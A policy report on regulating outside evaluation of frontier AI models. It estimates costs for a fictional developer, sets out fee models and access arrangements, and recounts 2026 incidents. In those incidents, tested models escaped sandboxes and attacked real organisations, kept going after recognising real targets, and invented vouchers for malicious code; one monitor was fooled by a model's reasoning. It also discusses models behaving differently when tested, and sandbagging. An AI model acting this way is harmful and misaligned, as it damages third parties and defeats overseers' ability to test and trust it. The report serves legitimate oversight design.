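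This makes the EU's ban on cheating hard to copy for AI. The ban covers vehicles "designed to incorporate" strategies that change their performance in tests. If Norvale-1 had learned to behave better in tests without help from Norvale, the company could truthfully say it hadn't designed the model to do so. An AI rule would need to cover the difference in behaviour whatever its cause, for example by requiring developers to look for it and report the findings.

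Disclosure would also be less complete. A carmaker can list its emission strategies because its engineers wrote them, and an authority with access to the software can look for code that checks the steering wheel. Norvale could describe how it trained its model but couldn't list everything the model had learned about tests, and the model's weights contain no code an inspector could read to find out.

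Changing the test would also help less with AI models than with cars. Volkswagen's software recognized tests by a few fixed signs, so a regulator could probably have defeated it by driving an unfamiliar pattern while turning the steering wheel. Keeping AI tests secret is still worthwhile, but a regulator can't assume that a capable model will mistake an unfamiliar test for real use.

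## What each variant costs and who should pay

A developer can keep old checkpoints or make a helpful-only model for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training. Only a large data-ablated model costs enough to make expense a strong argument against a mandate. For the cheaper variants, a delayed release could cost the developer far more than the variant.

The costs fall under five headings: computing to make the variant, computing to test it, staff, security, and delay. Companies publish few of these figures, so the estimates here are for Norvale, the fictional developer, and rest on the following assumptions:

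- Norvale-1 has two trillion parameters (its weights), uses all of them for every token, and learned from 30 trillion tokens in pretraining.
- Norvale rents 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their theoretical speed.
- Post-training costs between 1% and 20% as much as pretraining.
- A specialist costs $20,000 a week, including overheads.
- Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.
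- Norvale expects revenue of $1 billion in the model's first year.

The chip price is close to the $1.90–2.20 that the research group Epoch AI assumed for a large 2025 training run. The staff and revenue figures are guesses, and a regulator should replace them with the developer's own.

### Storing checkpoints and running them

At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Norvale-1's weights takes up 4 terabytes and costs $80 a month to store. To resume training exactly where it stopped, Norvale would also need the training algorithm's internal state. A common set-up uses 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. Storing all of this would take 28 terabytes and cost $560 a month.

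Suppose Norvale follows the retention schedule suggested earlier and keeps 15 checkpoints, weights only. It sells the model for two years, so it keeps three checkpoints for seven years and the other twelve for two. Storage comes to about $43,000, or $130,000 with two backups of everything. A specialist spending one day a week keeping the archive secure and readable would cost about $1.5 million over the seven years. Shortening the list of checkpoints would therefore save little on storage.

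Running a checkpoint costs more than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Norvale needs 50 chips to hold the weights and perhaps 64 to run the model. Running one copy for four weeks would cost about $86,000, and running ten in parallel about $860,000. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice (Samwald et al.) have already accepted costs of this kind, because the code requires them to give evaluation teams engineering support and enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs.

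### How to price a training run

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The model uses about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust its weights. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the sum is:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

This is roughly 1/440 of 10^25, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. O'Brien and colleagues measured a higher figure, 3.1 × 10^22, or about 1/320 of the threshold, mainly because they recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, to save memory. Each model took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips, which would cost about $31,000 at Norvale's prices.

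*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the chip's usable speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the hourly price. Pretraining Norvale-1 took 6 × 2 trillion × 30 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^26. An H100 can theoretically do 989 trillion operations a second, and Norvale gets 40% of that, so pretraining took about 253 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost $506 million.

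This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The most expensive runs may cost more now. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that the cost of frontier runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, which would put today's record well above $1 billion. But Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* still showed the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. The data covers only some models, so both figures are uncertain.

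Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule should count only the parameters used. If Norvale-1 used a tenth of its parameters for each token, pretraining would cost about $51 million.

### Making a helpful-only model

The cheapest method is to train the refusals out of the finished model. If this took 300 million tokens, Norvale would need one hundred-thousandth of the computing it used for pretraining, which would cost about $5,000, or $50,000 for ten attempts.

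Staff time costs more. Four specialists might spend four weeks making the version and checking its fidelity ($320,000), and two more might spend four weeks supporting the testers and securing the model ($160,000). With $860,000 of computing for the tests, the total is about $1.4 million, or 0.3% of the cost of pretraining.

Norvale could instead repeat post-training without the refusal examples, which would cost between $5 million and $101 million. The low end matches older practice. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Developers have since moved much more of their computing into post-training, so the high end may be more realistic for a new model.

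A regulator should therefore accept the cheap method unless the resulting model does badly on fidelity checks. A developer can avoid both costs by saving a checkpoint before it trains the model to refuse requests.

### Three ways to leave data out

**A small proxy.** Norvale could train two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, one with the documents and one without, for about $63,000. Filtering would add about $6,000. *Deep Ignorance* calculates that its most thorough filter used less than 1% as many operations as training, but filtering occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the chip-hours of a training run. A regulator that budgeted from operations alone would therefore underestimate the cost of filtering. Four specialists working for eight weeks would cost $640,000, so here too most of the money would go to staff.

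The proxy is cheap because it is much smaller than Norvale-1, which used about 16,000 times as much computing. A small pair of models can show whether a filter removes knowledge of virology, but not how a leading model would behave in a test.

Norvale could spend less by training a pair of models with a tenth of Norvale-1's parameters on a tenth of the tokens. Each model would need a hundredth of the computing, so the pair would cost about $10 million. Each would use about a sixth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-4, a 2023 model, though better training methods would make up some of the difference. This would be a sensible experiment to pay for before anyone considers a full-scale version.

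**Branching from a late checkpoint** would cost Norvale $51 million, plus $5–101 million for post-training. Norvale would return to the point where pretraining was 90% complete and repeat the rest without the chosen documents. It would need to have kept the full training state from that point, which costs only $560 a month. However, the model would already have been trained on any relevant documents in the first 90%, so a branch works best when the developer saves the relevant material for the end. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, put extra scientific text into a final stage that made up 9% of their training.

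**A full second run.** Repeating the full training run would cost $511–607 million. That is less than it cost to develop Norvale-1, because Norvale would not have to repeat its experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10–23% of research computing costs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A very large company could afford a second run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a second run would be a lot to spend on a variant that may not answer the regulator's question.

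The table assumes that a branch would take ten specialists six weeks and a full second run would take them twenty. It leaves out the testers' wages.

| Variant of Norvale-1 | Making or keeping it | Computing for tests | Staff and security | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 stored checkpoints | $43,000 | $86,000 per running copy | $1.5 million over seven years | None |
| Helpful-only, refusals trained away | $50,000 | $860,000 | $480,000 | Four weeks |
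| Helpful-only, post-training repeated | $5–101 million | $860,000 | $480,000 | As long as post-training |
| Pair of small proxies | $69,000 | Under $10,000 | $640,000 | Eight weeks |
| Branch from the 90% point | $56–152 million | $860,000 | $1.2 million | 11 days plus post-training |
| Full second run | $511–607 million | $860,000 | $4 million | 15 weeks plus post-training |

### What a delayed release costs

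Norvale expects to earn about $19 million a week. If it had to postpone the release by four weeks for tests of a helpful-only model, it would forgo $77 million in revenue, more than 50 times the cost of making and testing the variant.

The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would buy later and Norvale would not pay for the computing to serve them in the meantime. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. If Norvale's computing costs were the same share of its revenue, it would lose about $40 million.

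An established company can sell its older models while it waits. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter averaged about $127 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, each day's delay would have cost the company about $13 million in revenue.

Charnock and colleagues note that longer outside testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time. They suggest common standards, to shorten negotiations, and a single person at the company to coordinate each evaluation. A regulator can save more time by requiring the helpful-only model while the company's own safety tests are still under way, and by letting studies that explain a behaviour, such as comparisons of checkpoints, continue after release. It should not delay a release for a full second run, which would take at least 15 weeks.

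If the tests find a serious danger and the company delays the release to fix it, that delay is a benefit of testing and doesn't belong in the costs.

### Should the developer pay?

The case for making Norvale pay is that it earns the revenue from the model while other people bear much of the risk. A bill of $1.4 million would be about 0.14% of its first-year revenue. If taxpayers paid instead, Norvale would have less reason to make its models cheap to test, for example by saving the right checkpoint. Norvale might pass the cost on to customers, but then the model's price would just include the cost of checking it.

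This argument is weaker for research that helps everyone. If Norvale trained the $10 million pair and showed that withholding descriptions of tests works, its competitors would learn the result without paying. Each company would have a reason to wait for another to go first. It is fairer to charge Norvale for tests of its own model and to pay for general experiments from a shared fund.

Paying for the tests is also different from choosing and paying the tester. An evaluator that needs the next contract may give in to the developer, as PharmaKinetics did to Bolar.

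In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

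The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may not explain all of the improvement. Random assignment would also work less well for AI, because a team good at testing cybersecurity may know little about biological viruses. A regulator could instead choose from a list of qualified evaluators for each subject.

Evaluators have reputations to protect, and some, such as METR, decline payment from the companies they evaluate. That helps keep them independent, but they still rely on the companies for access. The safest arrangement is for the developer to make and host the variant at its own expense, and for the regulator to choose the testers and pay them from fees.

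### Fees, public money and shared funds

US drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. In fiscal year 2026, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and companies also paid an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved product covered by the programme. Carmakers pay far less. The EPA's 2004 rule set the fee for certifying a group of cars at about $34,000, and the agency adjusts it each year.

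A fee for testing AI models could fall between the two. If five outside specialists spent four weeks on each model, their wages would come to $400,000. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 models released since GPT-4 in 2023 that exceed the EU's threshold. If developers now release 20 such models a year, the wages would total $8 million, and a fee of $500,000 per model would leave $2 million for administration.

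Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. Every five years, the FDA negotiates targets with the drug industry for how quickly it reviews drugs. A 2008 analysis found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though the FDA disputed the data. An AI regulator should therefore collect the same fee whatever the result and not promise a quick decision in return.

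The fee would work better if it were based on revenue or training cost rather than profit, because AI developers can have large revenues and still make losses. The EU charges very large online platforms for supervising them, but caps the charge at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

Public money keeps testers from depending on the industry, and governments already use it to run the British and American testing institutes. It is the natural source for the $10 million experiment, since the results would belong to everyone. But budgets can shrink after an election, and if taxpayers paid for routine tests, they would be subsidising some very rich companies.

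A shared industry fund could also pay. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, about enough for one such experiment. But companies can use a voluntary fund's results without contributing, and contributors may prefer research that won't embarrass them. Such a fund is therefore better suited to building common testing tools than to paying for the tests that decide whether a model is safe.

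### Small and open-weight developers

Suppose a smaller company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. The model just reaches the EU's threshold, and pretraining costs about $14 million at Norvale's prices. The model fits on eight chips, so running ten copies for four weeks of tests costs about $108,000. But the company needs as many specialists as Norvale does, so a helpful-only model costs it about $590,000 in total. That is 4% of its pretraining cost, compared with 0.3% for Norvale.

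In the EU's code of practice, Samwald and colleagues say that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply where this is proportionate. These companies can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, and the Office "may provide support or resources". Because the Office doesn't have to help, companies can't rely on its support when they plan.

The FDA waives the application fee for a company's first drug if the company has fewer than 500 employees and no product on the market, but the company must still carry out the trials. Small AI developers should likewise get relief from fees but not from testing, because a model's dangers don't depend on the size of the company that made it. The employee limit would suit AI poorly, though. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has revenue of roughly $14 million per employee. At that rate, a company with 499 employees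 would bring in about $7 billion.

The EPA has a better rule for small carmakers, which can apply to pay 1% of their cars' expected retail value if that is less than the full fee. A similar cap of 1% of pretraining cost would reduce the smaller AI company's fee from $500,000 to $140,000. The regulator could also use its fund to lend the company specialists to make the variant, since staff account for most of the company's bill.

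Companies that publish their weights have a different complaint, which is that they may earn little from a model directly. A costly duty could persuade them to keep the next one private, which would hurt outside researchers. But several of the duties cost them less. Evaluators can train the refusals out of a published model themselves, and some developers publish checkpoints anyway, as O'Brien and colleagues did for most of their models. Testing before publication is the expensive part, and public money should cover it if the developer has little revenue.

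The duty would mostly not apply to universities and hobbyists. Training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes hundreds of times less compute than the EU's threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

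## How to give testers access without leaks or accidents

Outside testers can do most of their work on a helpful-only model or a checkpoint while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which greatly reduces the risk of theft. The model can still do harm during a test, as happened several times in 2026, so testers must also isolate the test environment and monitor the model as it runs.

### What can go wrong

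The worst leak would be of the model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to get the copies back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses this leak as its example of accidental exposure.

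A thief who steals only a login can use the model but not copy it, and loses access once someone notices. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the model's limited release began.

A tester could also misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest tester ends up with dangerous material, because a saved answer explaining how to make a toxin is hazardous wherever it is stored.

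Trade secrets can leak through the model's outputs or through people. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers have used these probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Test questions can also leak from evaluators to developers. A developer that finds an evaluator's questions in its logs could train its next model on them, which would make that model's score on the test unreliable.

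### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

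All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into fictional targets. Each was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

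In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The first search had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July, during 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so that they could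 download tools as a real attacker would.

### What the incidents show about special variants

In Anthropic's three July cases, the models ran without the public versions' filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic says they were not helpful-only models. AISI had also turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and it had not thought that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. Only the January case involved an early checkpoint, which may have had only part of its safety training, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as equivalent to the other three.

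The incidents show that safety training didn't keep safety-trained models within bounds once the filters were off. They are not evidence that helpful-only models are more dangerous to test. A containment rule should cover any test in which a model can use tools without its usual filters, even if the model is otherwise the public version.

A helpful-only model might still behave worse in such a test, although Anthropic compared the two versions of Mythos 5 and found little difference in how often they took harmful actions on their own initiative. The risk also depends on the model's tools, since a helpful-only model that can only answer chemistry questions and has no network connection can't attack anyone.

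Anthropic at first thought its cases were closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Newer models therefore reduce the need for containment but don't remove it.

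### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow the same practices as its own staff:

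- Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision, and fix what it finds.
- Confirm that the task has a solution within the permitted area.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
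- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

The third practice addresses a problem that also affected some of AISI's runs, in which a faulty prompt made it seem to the model that no permitted solution existed.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then introduced tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest cybersecurity exercise by early December, so the new precautions evidently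 did not prevent demanding tests.

Anthropic found that one new type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors should therefore also check where network traffic goes, regardless of the model's reasoning. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends logins that expire quickly and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown.

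### How much access a test needs

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question the model, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; turn filters on and off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Models with a significant jump in ability |
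| 3 | Also read and change the model's internal states and examine the filters directly | Models with a step change in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. They would also get more information at higher levels. At level 1, a developer would describe which hazardous topics its training data included. At level 3, it would provide its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the data.

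Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already offer level 2 without serious security risks. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried level 3 access to the model itself on any closed model.

With help from 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. Asking a model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could train an imitation on the answers, and a high risk that someone will learn to bypass the safeguards. Being able to read a model's internals, including its weights, carries a high risk of theft. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous, with high risks of tampering, bypassed safeguards and harmful use.

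A regulator should adjust these ratings before applying them to special variants, because they describe kinds of access, not versions of a model. Anyone who can query a helpful-only model can get harmful answers without a jailbreak, so the medium rating for harmful use through queries is probably too low. The high rating for tampering is based on the altered model reaching users. That risk mostly disappears if evaluators alter a separate copy and the developer then deletes it.

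The ratings are explicitly provisional, and they do not cover access by government regulators. Google supported the project, so a regulator may also want advice from people with no ties to a developer.

### Where the testing should happen

The level of access evaluators get doesn't determine where the model has to run. For example, a developer can let evaluators inspect a model's internal states remotely without sending them the weights. The five main arrangements differ in who controls the computers and who can see the test.

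Evaluators can use a **remote interface** to send questions or instructions to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can limit each login to one version and a few named people, and cancel it when the work ends. It can also cap how much data leaves the servers. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would leave room for more than 100 million words, but copying Norvale-1's 4 terabytes of weights at that rate would take about 11 years. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025.

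The main drawbacks are that evaluators can do only what the interface allows, and that the developer may be able to read their questions. Even so, this arrangement is enough for most tests of a helpful-only model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and AISI says this made its work on those safeguards possible.

Evaluators can work on the developer's premises, using its computers in a supervised room, and nothing leaves without a check. This suits work on a model's internal states, because remote access might send out large amounts of revealing data. American courts use a similar arrangement in software patent cases, letting the other side's experts read the source code on a computer with no network connection, under strict limits on copying. Bank and medicine regulators also inspect companies on site.

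However, the developer's staff can watch what evaluators do on site, and evaluators may struggle to use their own tools there. On-site work is also of little use to a small team on another continent. Charnock and colleagues recommend it as one option for deeper access, but the security measures they cite as examples come from other industries.

**A government facility** runs the model on computers the government controls and lets evaluators use secret test material that they could never send to a company. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing a Claude model in a top-secret environment in 2024 to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Few people have the necessary clearance, and the public may learn little about the results. The facility also needs enough chips to run the model, about 64 for each copy of Norvale-1.

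**Secure hardware.** Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it and produce a signed record of the software they are running. The developer could load its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions, and each could check the record before releasing its decryption key. Only results that both sides had agreed to release would leave the hardware. This would protect each side's secrets without requiring it to trust the other's staff.

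In a 2024 pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but used the small public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them for large models. Hardware flaws can also leak data. A regulator should fund further trials but not yet make a duty depend on this method.

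A developer can **transfer the weights** to evaluators, who can then run any test they like without the developer being able to watch or interrupt. Evaluators already work this way with open-weight models. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though for scientific research rather than independent safety testing. For a closed model, each extra copy gives thieves another target, and the developer has to trust the recipient to delete it.

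A regulator should start with the remote interface and ask for deeper access only when a particular test requires it. Even for a study like the one on o3's checkpoints, Norvale could host the copies and train them as the evaluators instruct. A suspicion of sandbagging might justify letting evaluators work on Norvale's premises. Probably no test of a closed model would justify sending its weights to several private evaluators.

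A shared facility could reduce the cost of the deeper arrangements. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes a cooperative platform with common rules for access, testing and data protection. Small evaluators would benefit most, since they wouldn't have to build their own secure systems or negotiate separately with each company. But the platform should let evaluators connect to models held elsewhere, because storing the helpful-only models of five developers would make it a more attractive target than any single developer.

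### Protecting the developer's secrets

Article 3 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 covers the independence and secrecy of outside experts appointed to evaluate a model. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence or security fails.

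A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. That flexibility matters because the people who know how to test leading models have usually worked with the companies that make them. The Commission could reasonably distinguish between an evaluator paid by a rival and one that only signed an agreement to get access to the rival's model.

Private evaluators usually sign non-disclosure agreements. These should protect technical secrets without letting the developer suppress bad results. If Norvale's agreement barred an evaluator from telling the regulator that the model had failed a test, it would defeat the purpose of outside testing. The law could void any such clause and give Norvale a short, fixed period to ask for redactions before the evaluator publishes.

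Contracts can also cover the dangerous material that tests produce. Hurel and colleagues suggest rules for how evaluators store and delete transcripts, and a requirement to tell the developer within hours about any dangerous ability they discover. They also want good-faith research protected from liability. Without that protection, an evaluator who finds something alarming may hesitate to report how they found it.

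### Protecting the tester's secrets

Article 2 of the same regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions out of the next model's training data. It also makes it harder for a company to learn which accounts belong to the Commission and treat them differently.

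But companies also use logs to detect stolen logins and models that are attacking outsiders. AISI discovered its incident because its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. If the Commission had Norvale switch off its logging and did no monitoring itself, a helpful-only model could run unmonitored.

The Commission could resolve this by taking over the monitoring. Norvale would record only which accounts were in use and how much data left its servers. An automatic monitor under the Commission's control would read the content, stop any dangerous run and alert both sides without showing Norvale the questions. The Commission would keep an encrypted record in case of an accident. The regulation permits a partial arrangement like this because it allows the Commission to restrict logging only as far as necessary.

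Test questions could still reach the developer if the Commission later proposed a fine. The developer would then have a right to see the evidence against it, including the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings. Under Articles 8 and 9, it would get versions with business secrets and other confidential information removed, while a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally see the documents in full. These outsiders can't work for the developer or pass the contents on to it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

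Norvale's outside experts could therefore check whether a test was fair without giving Norvale the questions. Evaluators should mark their unpublished tests as confidential from the start. The Commission can ask them to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the material as not confidential if they don't.

### What the public should be told

Two reviews by METR show that evidence withheld from the public can affect a reviewer's assessment. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

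In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take the estimate largely on trust.

Both reviews were still useful because METR told readers that evidence was missing. In the October review, it also said whether that evidence made the model look safer or more dangerous. A rule could require evaluators to disclose this in every published evaluation, along with the kind of evidence the developer removed and the reason it gave. The regulator would receive the unredacted report and could overrule a redaction.

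Some redactions are easy to justify, such as removing a working method for making a pathogen or details of an unrepaired weakness in a company's security. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its July incidents to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Commercial secrets deserve protection too, but a developer shouldn't be able to use them to hide a poor result. If Norvale's helpful-only model crossed a danger threshold, the public should learn that it did, even if the test questions and the model's answers stay secret.

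Other facts reveal little and should always be public: who did the test, which version they used, how long they had, what level of access they got, and whether they reached a conclusion. Without them, a reader can't tell a month's work on a helpful-only model from three days with the filters on.

Accidents should be reported on a faster timetable. Anthropic published its first three cases a week after it began searching for them, and AISI reported its incident within about a week of discovering it. But early reports can be wrong. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had said. A rule could require the basic facts within days, including the model version and which safeguards were off, and let the explanation follow later.

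Someone outside the organisation that had the accident should help write that later report. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from well beyond the incidents and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it. AISI also planned an outside review by METR. This is a sensible precedent because a government tester that loses control of a model should face the same scrutiny as a company.

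## How to word a requirement and check that it is met

Legislators have at least six options for evaluation-only variants, from voluntary supply by developers to a mandatory second full training run. The table shows what each would mean for Norvale, the fictional company, which has no helpful-only model and deletes its checkpoints after thirty days.

| Option | Kind of duty | What Norvale would have to do |
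|---|---|---|
| Voluntary supply | None | Nothing, unless it agrees to share |
| Equal access | Share | Let outside testers use any version its own testers used |
| Named checkpoints | Retain | Keep the versions on a list for a fixed time |
| Helpful-only model | Build | Make one |
| Small data-ablated model | Build | Train a small pair, with and without the chosen documents |
| Full-scale data-ablated model | Build | Repeat its whole training run |

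### Leaving supply to developers

Voluntary supply already works to some extent. CAISI, the US government's tester, often receives models with reduced safeguards, although no law entitles it to them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how member developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they think will produce the most useful results. A developer knows its training schedule, so it can offer a snapshot worth testing, whereas under a fixed rule testers might receive a version that is about to change.

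A developer that supplies versions voluntarily can also stop, or offer only the versions that make it look good. CDT (2025), an American digital rights group, argues that voluntary commitments are unstable because a company's willingness to keep them may change with its business incentives.

Supporters of voluntary supply can reply that governments, as large customers, can reward cooperation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would put real pressure on developers, but OpenAI wants those evaluations to assess the system as deployed, with its safeguards, so a company could pass without sharing a helpful-only model.

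The largest developers no longer argue for purely voluntary testing. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. In September, OpenAI again called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require large developers to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator.

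Neither proposal expressly requires a helpful-only model. Anthropic's would give evaluators access to a developer's "most capable models", and mentions versions with reduced safeguards only in its rules for how outsiders should protect them. A legislator who adopted either text would have to add a sentence requiring such versions.

### Equal access for outside testers

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI published the most detailed proposal for equal access. AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that, according to Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become effective and universal. The two organisations make three recommendations:

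- Evaluators should get, at minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools, and the internal states the model produces while it works.
- If a developer steers its model to make it less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent function.
- If the developer's own testers relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

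They suggest that governments could do this without a new law. The EU could issue guidance on what counts as "state of the art" access under its code of practice, and the United States could write the terms into its rules for buying AI.

Apollo tests models for developers, so it would benefit from wider access, but its argument is still good. If Norvale claims that a helpful-only model failed a test of dangerous capabilities, outsiders can't check the claim without that model, and sharing an existing version costs little. Charnock and colleagues think the EU's code probably already requires signatories to share checkpoints and helpful-only versions for full risk assessments. They reason that the code requires similar sharing after release, and that the risks and costs of sharing before release are about the same.

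Industry groups object to how broad such access could be. The draft access rules that the European Commission consulted on in April 2026 let it request every level of access that a company's employees have. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called this too open-ended in its *Input to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2026) and asked the Commission to delete the provision. BSA also warned that governments with weaker security or hostile aims might make similar demands. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) argued that the Commission should request access to a model only as a last resort, and preferably through an API.

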